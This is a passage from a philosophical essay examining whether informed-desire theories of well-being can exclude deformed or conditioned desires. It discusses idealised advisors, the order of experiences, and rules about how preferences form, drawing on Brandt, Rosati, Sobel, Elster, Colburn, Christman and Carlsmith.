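Superson's *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* claims that full information does not exclude deformed desires, which in the feminist literature are desires that people form in response to unjust social conditions. This may seem surprising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such desires typically involve deception about what a woman truly wants or what is in her interest, so one might expect a procedure that removes false beliefs to remove them too.

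Accurate information may not undo conditioning that has misled someone about her own interests. Suppose an upbringing has taught a woman that serving her husband is in her interest. On an idealised-preference theory, whether this belief is false depends on what she would want once informed, so the information cannot include "this is bad for you" without assuming the answer. It can include only ordinary facts, such as how much time and money it takes to meet conventional standards of beauty, how this holds back her career, and who profits from it. These facts may well weaken her desire to conform if she also wants the career. But the philosopher Sandra Bartky argues that a woman's sense of herself as desirable can depend on conforming, and knowing the price of cosmetics will not give her another way to see herself.

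The philosopher Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is another example. She tends not to form interests of her own and ranks those she does have below her husband's. Superson writes in *Feminist Ethics* that when pressed to justify this, the wife at best answers that deference to her husband and family is a woman's proper role. Andrea Westlund, whose account of autonomy Superson is explaining, contrasts her with a woman who can justify her deference, for example by saying that the Bible commands it. Westlund counts only the second woman as autonomous. Yet the religious woman may be more open to correction by the facts, because evidence can at least bear on what the Bible commands and on its authority. Evidence can also correct the Deferential Wife's belief that women are less capable than men, if her view of her role rests on that, but it has nothing to contradict if her view rests on no further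 belief.

Most people have desires besides their conditioned ones, and accurate information can help them act on these. Uma Narayan distinguishes "dupes of patriarchy", who have only deformed desires, from women who bargain with it. Her main example is a group of Sufi Pirzada women whose community expects them to wear the burqa. They know that it is uncomfortable and makes them prone to injury, and they weigh this against the damage to their reputations if they go without it. A woman with such mixed desires can use new information, perhaps about a way to keep her standing with less discomfort or risk of injury. Accurate information could therefore plausibly undo conditioning for many people, especially those who have only partly adapted.

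Bridget has no competing desires of this kind, and she already knows what other lives are like. But Brandt's procedure can do more than tell her about careers. It can also work on the associations her parents created. Because of their coldness, she may still dread asking for anything. She could remind herself, repeatedly and vividly, that the coldness came from two particular people and that others do not respond that way. Her dread might then fade, much as Piper's joyless adult might lose her aversion to play. Once Bridget could ask for things without fear, she might find that she wants things she had never dared to want.

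Her desire to serve might fade too, once she saw that her parents' affection had depended on it, or she might remember their praise fondly and want to serve even more. Narayan's bargainers give some reason to doubt that any real person's desires are as uniform as Bridget's. But premise 1 requires only some conditioning that leaves no mistake that information could correct, and Brandt himself allowed for early learning that no amount of information would undo. His test also makes Bridget's good depend on how effective her parents were. If they left her desire to serve weak enough to fade, service may not be good for her, but if they began early and fixed the desire firmly, it survives the procedure and counts as rational.

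## Could the process of becoming fully informed itself distort the person?

Attending to the facts may not be enough to undo what Bridget's parents did. A stronger idealisation procedure would let her try out other lives, so that she knows them from the inside. But an experience powerful enough to show her what a geologist's life is like may also change what she cares about. Her judgement after trying these lives may then be a poor guide to what is good for her as she was at the start.

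### Why facts are not enough

Shemmer points out that someone choosing between two films cannot learn from information about them, however well she understands it, how they would affect her. He thinks only a person who has experienced the films could know. A choice between lives raises the same problem on a larger scale, so some versions of the theory require the idealised self to have experienced every life available to the actual person.

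The requirement goes back to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, which, as Sobel explains, helped inspire idealised-preference theories. Under this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being. Sobel's own reason for idealising also requires more than facts, because he thinks an accurate understanding of an option includes what living it would feel like.

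Some theorists require less than full information. David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth, and Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs. Sobel suggests that they required less because a person can have an accurate sense of an option without knowing every truth. But imagining an experience accurately may be no safer than having it. Someone who imagines bereavement accurately enough to know how it feels has presumably felt something close to grief, and grief changes people.

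### When vivid awareness corrupts

Allan Gibbard made a related objection to Brandt in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He argued that vivid awareness of the facts can corrupt a sound motive. An honest official who refuses bribes may know roughly what the money would buy but not dwell on it. If he pictured the house by the lake every evening for a month, he might start to accept bribes, even though the picture could be accurate in every detail. On Brandt's test, his aversion to bribes would be irrational because it faded when he vividly imagined the facts, though most of us would say he had given in to temptation.

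A defender of the test could require the official to picture everything equally vividly, including his own trial and the applicants who lose their permits. This would help, but some facts are much easier to picture than others. A house by a lake makes a strong image, whereas a slight loss of public trust in a licensing office hardly makes one. If the procedure adjusts the images to give each the influence it deserves, somebody has to decide how much each deserves.

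The defender might also say that bribes could be good for the official even though taking them is wrong, since a theory of well-being need not guarantee honesty. That is a fair reply to this example, but vivid information can also undermine a motive that concerns only the person's own life. A man who has given up gambling for his own sake may know the odds exactly and still return to the casino if he relives his one great win in enough detail. Railton's advisor could foresee this and want his actual self not to dwell on the win. But the advisor has to be vividly informed too, so he must have dwelt on it himself, and the defender needs some reason to think that this did not distort him.

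### An advisor the person has no reason to heed

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argued that an advisor may be a poor guide even if nothing has corrupted her. Norlin (1995) sets out the article's two main arguments in a review. One starts from the requirement that a person's good connect with what she cares about, which is close to Railton's own worry about alienation. To understand all of a person's options, the advisor needs emotional capacities that the person may lack.

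Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor, the fully informed version of herself, can understand how uncomfortable this makes them only by empathising with them, and may then want the actual woman to be gentler. But if the actual woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of herself who is obsessed with chocolate would want her to.

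As Shemmer reports the argument, the woman could protest that the fully informed person is not really her. Rosati was unsure how much this protest proves. She did not think the advisor must be the same person in the ordinary sense. The advisor's reactions can have authority if they address the concerns that led the person to seek a better-informed view. A woman who has begun to wonder why her friends avoid her has such a concern, so she has reason to listen to someone who knows how they feel. If she has never wondered, it is less clear why she should listen. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted for them.

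Rosati also worried that full information would require so many changes to a personality that they might introduce traits we would find repugnant, which the advisor's wants would then reflect. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the changes are beneficial, so the advisor's judgements keep their authority. This reply needs a standard of benefit. If "beneficial" means good for the person, the reply assumes what the theory was supposed to explain. If it means that she will approve of the changes afterwards, her approval doesn't show that they were good for her, since Bridget also approved of her year in the community.

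Beaulieu could appeal instead to the ideals a person already has, since he counts these as part of her motives. The blunt woman may wish she were more sensitive, in which case she already wants to become more empathetic. Rosati's own positive test also gives the actual person a say, provided she is calm and considers the information ordinarily available to her. But Bridget's ideal is to serve, so appealing to her existing ideals would not support the experiences most likely to change them.

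### Comparing lives from nowhere in particular

Rosati's other argument questions whether such an advisor is possible. A person can easily choose between liquorice and peach ice cream because she can taste both without becoming someone else. It is harder for her to choose between caring closely about how other people feel and stubbornly ignoring their feelings, because she is also choosing which sensitivities to develop and which to suppress, and normally only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each kind of life. In Norlin's summary, an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be "psychologically so chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

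Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that the advisor can't learn what each life is like by experiencing them in turn, because each life affects how she experiences the next. His example is a first kiss. A person has many possible first kisses, with different people and in different circumstances, and a fully informed advisor would need to know what each would be like. But once she has experienced one, the others can't feel as they would to someone who has never kissed anyone. What many ordinary lives are like depends on inexperience in the same way. An advisor who has already governed a country and sailed round the world cannot find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village.

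The order of the experiences can also determine which life the advisor prefers. Suppose that Ines is choosing between a convent and a trading floor, and that she cares only about tranquillity and excitement. The convent offers 10 units of tranquillity and 2 of excitement, and the trading floor offers 2 of tranquillity and 10 of excitement. Let *w* be the weight she gives to tranquillity, so that 1 − *w* is the weight she gives to excitement. Then:

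> Value of the convent = 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*
>
> Value of the trading floor = 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 8*w*

Ines starts with *w* = 0.5, so she values each life at 6 and has no preference. The idealisation procedure gives her a year of each. A year in the convent moves *w* towards 1, and a year on the trading floor moves it towards 0. Whichever year comes first moves *w* 60 per cent of the way. Her outlook is more settled by the second year, so that year moves *w* only 20 per cent of the way from its new value towards the other end.

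| Order | *w* after one year | *w* after two years | Value of convent | Value of trading floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convent, then trading floor | 0.80 | 0.64 | 7.12 | 4.88 |
| Trading floor, then convent | 0.20 | 0.36 | 4.88 | 7.12 |

In either order, Ines ends up with accurate memories of both lives and no false beliefs. Yet she prefers whichever life she lived first, the convent or the trading floor. The requirement of full information doesn't determine which Ines to consult. If we average their valuations, each life scores 6, as it did before the procedure began.

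The numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the pattern. If each year closed 40 per cent of the gap, Ines would prefer whichever life she had tried last. The order also stops mattering if her initial leaning is strong enough. With the original percentages, she would always choose the convent if she started with *w* above about 0.94, and always choose the trading floor if she started below about 0.06. So the procedure gives a stable answer to people who had nearly made up their minds, but not to those in the wide range in between, who most need advice.

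The testers in Sobel's ice-cream example could deal with this by varying the order of the flavours and cleansing the palate between them. Both precautions make sense if the taster has a settled liking that earlier flavours obscure, but Ines had no settled preference between the two lives to uncover.

### The amnesia repair

The closest we could come to stopping one experience from affecting the next would be to make the advisor forget. In the version Sobel considers, she lives one life, forgets it, lives the next as if it were her only one, and so on. After living them all, she recovers every memory and makes her judgement. This way, she experiences each first kiss as a first kiss, and neither of Ines's years affects how she experiences the other.

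Sobel thinks this only postpones the problem. The advisor has to judge at the end, when she remembers everything, and remembering a life from one outlook may be very different from living it with another. A woman who has recovered the memories of a thousand worldly lives may remember her years as a devout nun with amusement or pity, and no longer see the convent as the nun saw it. If we let the nun judge instead, we have to let the trader judge as well, and they may disagree.

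Sobel also doubts that the advisor would come through the process sane. A theorist could stipulate that she does, but a mind able to absorb all those lives at once might be too unlike the actual person to speak for her. The theorist also has to choose, before the process begins, which stage of a life to idealise, since a person's fully informed self at twenty may disagree with her fully informed self at fifty. Some writers have proposed a parliament of simulated selves to settle such disagreements.

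These cases are easier for hedonists, who only need to know which life felt better while it lasted. For that, the advisor needs an accurate memory of the feelings, and her present outlook matters much less. Two very different advisors could agree that the trader enjoyed herself more than the nun. But an idealised-preference theory depends on which life the advisor *wants* for the person, and she may well want a less pleasant one.

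Conflicting standpoints can arise without any superhuman advisor. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows that he will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and being married if he doesn't. More information would not obviously help, because he already knows how he would feel in each case, and the standard he would use to judge the choice depends on what he chooses. Bykvist argues that there is a more basic problem than finding a stable standard, because a theory risks incoherence if it holds that preferences determine what is better for us while desires determine what is good for us.

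### Asking for less than everything

Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that the idea of an ideal advisor raises awkward difficulties, not that such an advisor is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything about a person's options. It could instead mean everything the person herself is capable of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept a theory of that sort.

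This is a sensible retreat. Bridget could not live a thousand lives, but she could spend a summer on a geological survey and a winter alone by the sea, and we can make a reasonable guess at how these would affect her. Sobel, who called full-information accounts unworkable in 1994, wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available, though he granted that they faced other serious criticisms.

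But the retreat does not remove the problem of order, because Ines tried only two lives for a year each, which is well within human capacity. What a person is capable of knowing also depends on her upbringing. If Bridget's parents taught her to shrink from asking for anything, she may now be unable to appreciate some pleasures even when someone offers them to her. If the theorist left those pleasures out, her parents would have limited what counts as informed for her. To include them, the theorist would have to say which change in her character must come first.

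Shemmer accepts that Sobel and Rosati's objection succeeds against Railton's theory in its usual form. He says without argument that the only coherent interpretation of the theory can avoid it. That interpretation limits what the informed self may want for the actual self. In his example, a man's informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the information permitted but did not require. The informed self wants the actual man to convert too. Converting would be unreasonable from the actual man's standpoint, even if he knew what his informed self wanted.

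Shemmer therefore proposes that the advice must be justifiable to the actual person, at least in principle. The person need not understand the justification, provided that someone they have good reason to trust could understand it. Advice that fails this condition "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". The condition would block the worst result in Bridget's case. The converted Bridget wants her earlier self to leave her brother and obey the rule, but nothing she learned in the community gives her earlier self, or anyone her earlier self has good reason to trust, a reason to do so.

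The condition protects people from conversions they have no reason to want, but it also excludes some changes that seem to be improvements. Suppose a man's informed self has come to love opera after long training. If the actual man wants more pleasure in his life, the informed self can explain why the training is worthwhile. But if opera gives the informed self something the actual man has never cared about and could not describe, a trustworthy friend may have no explanation to pass on. Shemmer concedes that the one interpretation he finds workable conflicts with standard intuitions about what is good for a person.

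### Insight or hijacking?

Three thought experiments by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith show how hard it can be to tell a discovery from a corruption. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too, and must decide whether her idealisation procedure should include reading it. If she leaves it out, she lacks an experience that has convinced many other people. If she includes it, she will come out an egoist who thinks the novel showed her a better way to live. She can predict this beforehand, but she cannot tell from that prediction whether she would have learned something or been brainwashed.

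Carlsmith also imagines machines that produce bliss. People who spend time in them regularly come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such a strong reward signal. The signal is the same kind that comes with travel, good food or romantic love. Someone who now cares more about other things than about pleasure would change her mind if she went in. Mill's test seems to favour the machines, since people who have tried both prefer them to ordinary life. These people may have found out how good the experience is, or they may have become addicted and be glad of it.

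The remaining case takes the demand for full information literally. No human brain could hold everything there is to know, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny, intricate machines that are computing something humans have no concept for. The being warily compares it to happiness and to abstract jazz, and says it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but the being gravely tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether it has seen something precious that he can't see or has simply become an alien.

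Railton could answer that the advisor in his theory doesn't recommend the advisor's own pleasures. The enormous Carlsmith, asked what to want for the human Carlsmith in his actual circumstances, might well recommend puppies. This is a good reply if the question is what would benefit the human Carlsmith, but it is less helpful for his own question, which is what is valuable from his point of view, whether or not he benefits from it. It also doesn't explain why the enormous Carlsmith's opinion should carry any weight. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down an old dog should consult a galaxy-sized mind that developed from the dog. If that seems absurd, we need to explain why the human case is different.

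Noggle observed that personality traits have no test comparable to the truth of a belief, and the same problem arises here. An orator who persuades his audience that two plus two is five has misled them, however enlightened they feel, but a subjectivist has no independent fact against which to check a basic desire. A complete description of the world would include how the novel and the machine change people, but it would not show which changes were discoveries and which were corruptions unless it already contained a standard for telling them apart.

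As Carlsmith acknowledges, a fully informed person has one advantage, because she need not hesitate in case she learns something new. But if a person cannot work out what to want for its own sake from her present knowledge, as subjectivists in Hume's tradition believe, it is hard to see how more knowledge of the same kind would help.

In practice, most ways of becoming informed might lead a given person to much the same values. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. It would make the order of the person's experiences much less important, but it would not show that the resulting values were sound. If every route to full information includes the novel, and the novel converts everyone who reads it to egoism, then all the altruist's informed selves will agree as egoists.

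How the novel persuades might reveal that it distorts the reader. Carlsmith considers a test that counts against a method of persuasion if the method would have worked whatever its message, as a pattern of flashing pixels might if it could make people believe anything. But people also become attached to whichever town and family they grow up in, and few of us regard this as brainwashing. The novel might pass the test, because its power could come entirely from what it says.

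## Can a rule about how preferences were formed exclude conditioning without judging what is preferred?

The most popular way out of the dilemma is a formation rule, which judges a preference by how it was formed and not by what is preferred. Carlsmith's test for methods of persuasion resembles such rules. If a formation rule worked, a theorist could exclude Bridget's wish to obey on the grounds of what the community did to her, without taking a view on whether obedience makes for a good life.

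Philosophers of education have had a similar hope. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, divides theories of indoctrination into those that define it by what someone teaches, by how she teaches it or by the result. A theory that looks only at method can condemn a teacher who drills a true doctrine into her pupils and excuse one who argues honestly for a false one. A formation rule would treat desires in the same way. Added to the earlier formula, it gives:

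> *x* is good for A if and only if I(A) wants *x* for A, and the history of that want passes rule F.

F is neutral about content if its verdict stays the same when we change the object of a desire but keep its history fixed. A neutral F must therefore give the same verdict on the year that taught Bridget to obey and on the benign version, in which the same methods taught her that her life matters as much as her brother's.

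The best-known rules come from philosophers writing about autonomy, not well-being. A theorist who applies them to well-being must also defend the claim that a desire counts towards a person's good only if that person formed it autonomously.

### Elster's list and Colburn's repair

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, objected to measuring welfare by wants that people have fitted to their limited options. He thought autonomy was to desires what good judgement is to beliefs, but he could not find a satisfactory definition of it. He therefore treated it as a "mere residual", so that a desire counts as autonomous if it did not come from any of a short list of irrational mechanisms, including adaptation to what is available. As Colburn objects, this is circular, because we need to know what is wrong with a mechanism before we put it on the list, and Elster's explanation is that it undermines autonomy.

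Elster approved of character planning, in which a person consciously shapes her wants to fit what she can achieve, but not of adaptation. Colburn considers three ways Elster might distinguish the two, and rejects them all. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. He also says that adaptation happens without the person's awareness, but so does becoming hungry, and that doesn't make eating a threat to autonomy.

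Elster's remaining suggestion is that in character planning, a person reshapes her preferences according to which preferences she wants to have. Colburn answers with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also wishes she had no such disobedient preferences. If this wish leads her to lose the preference, she has not obviously become more autonomous, because the wish came from her upbringing.

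Colburn's own rule concerns covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's commitment only while she is unaware of it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They suppose that they want it for its own merits. If someone tells them about the frames, they may go on wanting it, but either they now have reasons of their own or they regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a preference that they sincerely hold. The influence behind the fox's disdain for the grapes is covert in the same way, since he could not go on believing them sour if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach.

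Colburn offers this as a necessary condition for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient. A desire that fails the condition is one the person did not decide on for herself, though a desire that meets it may still be flawed in another way.

### Resistance and exchangeable messages

John Christman's rule depends on how the person would react to the history of her desire. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, Christman began with the theories of Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who explained autonomy by a person's attitudes to her own desires, and added a historical component. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman laid down in 1991. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

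1. she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman uses "resistance" to mean taking action to counteract the process, and "minimal rationality" to mean little more than consistency. His rule can conflict with Colburn's, because a person might have resisted an influence that would have worked just as well in the open, or welcomed one that needed secrecy.

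Carlsmith's test can also serve as a rule about how preferences were formed. It would discount a desire if the same process, given a different message, could just as easily have produced a quite different desire. The rule would discount desires produced by Carlsmith's flashing pixels. It is harder to apply to ordinary persuasion, because the result depends on how broadly we describe the process.

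Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, imagines two people who want to give more to charity. Annie watches news reports of suffering, and Bernard listens to a charismatic crowd chanting "yay charity!" Both end up giving a fifth of their income. Kelters thinks Annie's method is better, but not because it could have had only one result. Annie could have made herself a racist by watching only true reports of wrongdoing by members of one race. If the process is described as "watching true reports", she fails the any-content test, as Bernard does. If it is described as "watching these particular reports", she passes, but so does Bernard, because that particular chant would not have made him a racist.

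### Five histories

Bridget's year in the community can stand for brainwashing, and Tomas's childhood for an ordinary upbringing. His parents sent him to violin lessons and praised him when he practised, and he now loves music. In a third case, a woman loves the port where she grew up, but would have loved another town if her parents had settled there. In a fourth, a man spends a year reading scripture and praying with believers, and comes to want a life of worship. In the last, which comes from Colburn, someone who has failed to change her own wants goes for help to an expert in covertly changing people's preferences.

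If Elster's rule excludes changes that happen behind a person's back, the four rules give these verdicts:

| History | Elster | Colburn | Christman | Any-content test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainwashing | Unclear, since Bridget attended every session | Admits, if it would work on someone who knew how it worked | Excludes, if exhaustion stopped her reflecting | Excludes |
| Ordinary upbringing | Excludes much of it | Admits most of it | Admits, if Tomas would not have resisted | Excludes much of it |
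| Love of one's home town | Excludes | Admits | Admits | Excludes |
| Religious conversion | Admits, if deliberate | Admits, if it would survive his knowing what moved him | Admits, unless he would have resisted | Depends on whether the teaching or the company changed him |
| Self-arranged conditioning | Admits, as character planning | Admits, because she chose it openly | Admits | Excludes |

Most people would want a rule that excludes the brainwashing and admits at least the violin and the port. The any-content test excludes all three, because Tomas's parents could have used the same praise to make him love chess, and the woman would have come to love almost any town she grew up in. Colburn's rule admits the port. She can correctly say that she loves it because she grew up there, so the explanation does not depend on her ignorance.

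The same reasoning causes trouble in Bridget's case. Colburn treats brainwashing into a cult as a clear example of covert influence, because an observer explaining the recruit's commitment would ignore her "rapturous account of seeing the light". But nobody hid anything from Bridget. She can say accurately that hours of recitation and short nights changed what she cares about, and that she is grateful for them.

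Colburn could reply that she thinks she obeys because the rule matters, whereas an observer would mention only the recitation. But the port case has a similar gap. The woman may talk about the port's light and harbour, while an observer would mention only that she grew up there. If this gap is enough to make an influence covert, love of one's home town is suspect too.

Rules about how preferences were formed differ on religious conversion because the term covers such different events. CESNUR, a centre for the study of new religions, quotes Anthony and Robbins's summary of brainwashing theories, according to which conditioning overwhelms a convert's free will, implants false ideas and lays a "false self" over the authentic one. A convert who spent a year reading and praying may say the opposite, that his old self was false and the new one is who he really is. A complete record of that year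 would not show whether he or the theories are right. A critic who calls the new self false needs some standard besides the history.

### Childhood

A strict rule would discount almost everything people learn to want as small children. Parents choose a child's surroundings, encourage some interests and discourage others long before the child can weigh reasons. Ranalli raises the possibility that some indoctrination is unavoidable. Discounting these early desires would also undermine most later ones, because people choose their later pursuits by standards they acquired earlier. Tomas may have decided at sixteen that music was worth the hours of practice, but he relied on tastes he owed to his parents.

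A theorist could make an exception for children, and Kelters gives a reason to. Parents often get a child to behave by repeating that her favourite cartoon character does things that way, though many people would call it a dirty trick if a propagandist used the technique on adults. Kelters explains the difference by the value of responding to reasons, which young children cannot yet do. He is writing about moral dispositions, but the point would apply to other desires too. However, Bridget's parents began when she was small, so the exception would cover the conditioning that did most to make her who she is.

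We could also judge an upbringing by what it leaves the child able to do later. Tomas could give up the violin without losing his parents' affection, whereas Bridget came to dread asking for anything. This amendment doesn't refer to what either of them wants, and it roughly succeeds in separating conditioning from other kinds of upbringing.

But a rule that discounts preferences because people were trained not to question them is not quite neutral. A religious order that trains its novices never to question their vocation may hold that such doubts are a vice, and applying the rule to them means siding against the order. The rule also does not cover an upbringing that leaves someone able to question her desires but fixes them so firmly that questioning never changes them.

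### The conditioned person's approval

Christman's rule makes the person's own reaction decisive, so a theorist has to specify when that reaction takes place. Kelters recounts Christman's example of a cult member who mindlessly repeats its creed two weeks after joining. She may accept what the cult did to her, but Christman attributes her acceptance to the irrationality the cult caused.

This answer does not fit Bridget, who reasons consistently and is not deceiving herself. Christman told Mele that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present, not only in reflection on how the desire developed. Mele calls that promising, but Bridget would meet it too. The second condition may still exclude her year, since people reflect badly on very little sleep. Suppose, then, that she sleeps well and has plenty of time to think for the next five years, and approves of the year as warmly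 as ever. The community's procedure may be self-ratifying, meaning that anyone who has gone through it approves of having done so.

Bridget at thirty-nine would have given the opposite verdict, because she would have fought anything that might make her indifferent to her brother. But people also fight changes that improve them. A man whose family taught him to despise foreigners might have avoided the friendships that ended his contempt, if he had foreseen their effect. Consulting only his earlier self would therefore preserve his prejudice. Relying only on the later self doesn't solve the problem, since that would endorse any conditioning thorough enough to make people approve of it.

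Prior consent is not enough either. Kelters imagines Linda, who knows that a cult would use social pressure and sleep deprivation on her until she mindlessly repeated its creed. The cult gives free healthcare to the families of fully indoctrinated members, and her daughter needs an operation that Linda cannot afford. Thinking clearly, Linda decides to join. She meets Christman's conditions, yet Kelters thinks the cult still does something awful to her. She consents because of the healthcare, so her consent is not evidence that she finds the method acceptable.

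Christman could require a person to accept the process for the sake of the desires it will give her. That would rule out Linda's new desires and keep those of someone who hires Colburn's master because she wants to become more patient. But Friedman's obedient wife could also hire him, to make her love washing the dishes. She would meet the requirement, yet end up with the preference her upbringing had been pushing her towards.

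### Cheap desires, freely chosen

Richard Arneson objects that even when people form their desires autonomously, they can replace serious desires with easily satisfied ones. For example, a woman wants to write a history of the valley where she lives, but the archive is far away, the work is slow, and she will probably never finish. Calm and fully informed, she decides to train herself to want something easier. After a year she wants only to complete a crossword every day, and she nearly always succeeds. In one of Arneson's own cases, a pill brings about this kind of change.

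Nothing about how the woman's preferences changed was covert, and she did not resist the change, so Elster would have to call it character planning. On his account, the crosswords therefore count fully towards her good, and the exchange has served her well. Anyone who thinks she has lost something cannot explain the loss by how she came to want crosswords, and has to say that writing the history was a better thing to want. Colburn mentions a related worry of David Zimmerman's, that Elster cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which a person with drastically reduced options consciously gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy.

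A defender of formation rules can deny that the woman has lost anything, since most people give up some ambitions and some are wise to do so. Tore Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, argues against Elster that adjusting one's desires to what is possible does not fundamentally conflict with autonomy or rationality. This is plausible for someone who stops hoping to be an Olympic sprinter at fifty. But the defender has to say the same about someone who deliberately reduces her desires to almost nothing, provided she understands what she is doing, and so has to accept that a person's good can shrink to whatever she has taught herself to want.

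### Whether the history explains anything

Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring. He argues that when it is wrong to treat an adaptive preference as a guide to someone's good, the adaptation does not explain why.

One test is to keep the history fixed and change the desire. Suppose a man who is too poor to travel comes to love the birds in his garden, and a woman who is too poor to leave her uncle's house comes to want only his approval. Poverty narrowed both people's options, and both adjusted. Yet few people would hesitate to count the man's time with the birds towards his good, while many would hesitate to count the uncle's approval towards the woman's. A second test keeps the desire fixed and changes the history. Suppose another man loves the birds in his garden but could have travelled and always preferred to stay there. The birds seem to contribute as much to the first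 man's good as to the second's.

Covert influence raises the same doubt. If Crisp's cinema audience thoroughly enjoy their ice cream, it seems good for them, even if the advertising was underhand. A theorist who discounts desires because they are not autonomous has to explain why the ice cream is worth less to these people than to someone who chose it unprompted. If the theorist replies that autonomy is itself valuable, then it is one good among others, and a person who lacks it could still benefit from getting what she wants.

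A preference's history can still be useful evidence. If the woman in her uncle's house stopped mentioning her own wishes soon after she moved in, a friend has reason to suspect that she still has some. The history also affects whether anyone has wronged her. Neither point shows that getting what she now wants does her less good because of how she came to want it. Colburn argues that people who do not care about autonomy need to explain why adaptive preferences are a problem at all. Dorsey can answer that adaptation is not a problem in itself.

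### Rosati's good parents

Rosati (2006), in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good*, considers what preference formation is like when it goes well, rather than listing the ways it goes wrong. Nobody can satisfy every desire in a finite life, so each person has to work out a "coherent, stable, and attractive ordering of aims". Good parents prepare a child for this task by trying to raise a happy, autonomous agent and by shaping her preferences to be consistent and responsive to information.

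They also give her a sense of her own worth. Rosati distinguishes this from self-esteem, which depends on a person's merits. Someone with a sense of her worth takes herself to matter whether or not she has done anything impressive. Rosati thinks that without this sense, a person would see no reason to do anything for her own sake.

This account can distinguish Tomas from Bridget, although both sets of parents used praise. We can suppose that Tomas's parents loved him just as much in the weeks when he didn't practise the violin. Bridget's parents turned cold when she asked for anything, so she learned that she mattered only when she was useful. We can draw this distinction without judging service a bad thing to want, since a woman secure in her own worth might still choose to keep house for her brother.

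Rosati's account of parenting is a good answer to the worry about childhood, because it explains how parents can shape a child's desires without harming her. But it depends on judgements about value, and Rosati says that it is normative. She uses "happy" to mean a positive or flourishing state, however that is best understood. An idealised-preference theorist could not use her account to select the desires that determine a person's good, because he would already need to know what flourishing is for a child. Rosati avoids this circle because she does not think a person's good consists merely in satisfying well-formed preferences. She also assumes that persons have value, an essentially Kantian idea, and she admits that attempts to defend it have not been especially successful.

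### What neutrality costs

Kelters proposes a rule that would repair the any-content test. Other things being equal, an influence on someone's moral dispositions is legitimate only if it shows her a reason for the change and she changes because of the content of that reason. Annie's reports pass because they show her the people she might help. Bernard's chant fails because it shows him nothing, and a cosmic ray that made someone kinder would fail for the same reason, however welcome the result. The rule would clearly exclude Bridget's year if we extended it to desires about one's own life.

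To apply it, though, we have to decide which facts are reasons for which desires. Bridget's parents showed her, truthfully, that her waiting on her brother made him comfortable. His comfort is surely some reason to help him, but people who disagree about her life are disagreeing about whether it is a reason to want nothing else. Nor can we derive a neutral rule from clear cases of brainwashing because, as Kelters observes, to call something "brainwashing", like calling it "murder", is already to condemn it.

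Colburn's test does not require that decision. Whether an influence would survive discovery is a question of psychological fact, and the answer could be the same whichever doctrine the community taught. For the same reason, the test does little for Bridget. The recitation was open, so a year of obedience and a year of learning that her life matters would both pass. The any-content test would also be neutral if a theorist fixed in advance how broadly to describe a process, but it would exclude both years and much of Tomas's love of music. Christman's rule relies on the person's own judgement, and its result for Bridget depends on whether we ask her before or after the year.

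So a formation rule can avoid a hidden judgement about content, but none of these rules does that while also separating brainwashing from an ordinary upbringing. The amendments that come closest assume that it matters whether a person can question her desires, or whether she thinks she counts for anything. These assumptions are views about a good life, but they leave most of it open. For example, believing that Bridget matters as much as her brother does not settle whether she should be a geologist, a nun or his housekeeper.

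## Can a person's own standards decide which idealised self counts?

A theorist who needs a view about how people should live could use the person's own view instead of imposing his. If Bridget has standards for whose judgement to trust, we could use them to decide which idealised Bridget counts. We could then exclude her year in the community because she rejects it, and nobody could accuse us of paternalism.

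### Rosati's two-level test

Rosati proposed a test of this kind in her 1996 paper *Internalism and the Good for a Person*. Internalism here is the view that something can be good for a person only if it is suitably connected to her psychology. The test offers a reply to the philosopher Mark Johnston's complaint, quoted by Noggle, that someone who learns that an ideal observer disagrees with him may coherently answer "So what?"

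Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains the test by distinguishing two sets of conditions. Ordinary optimal conditions are the ones in which most of us make most of our judgements. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in a state of intense emotion. Ideally authoritative conditions, which Hawkins calls C*, improve a person's judgement until it can't go wrong. Something can be good for a person only if:

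1. in C*, when she considers her actual situation as someone about to enter it, she would want that thing for her actual self; and
2. in ordinary optimal conditions, she cares what she would want in C*.

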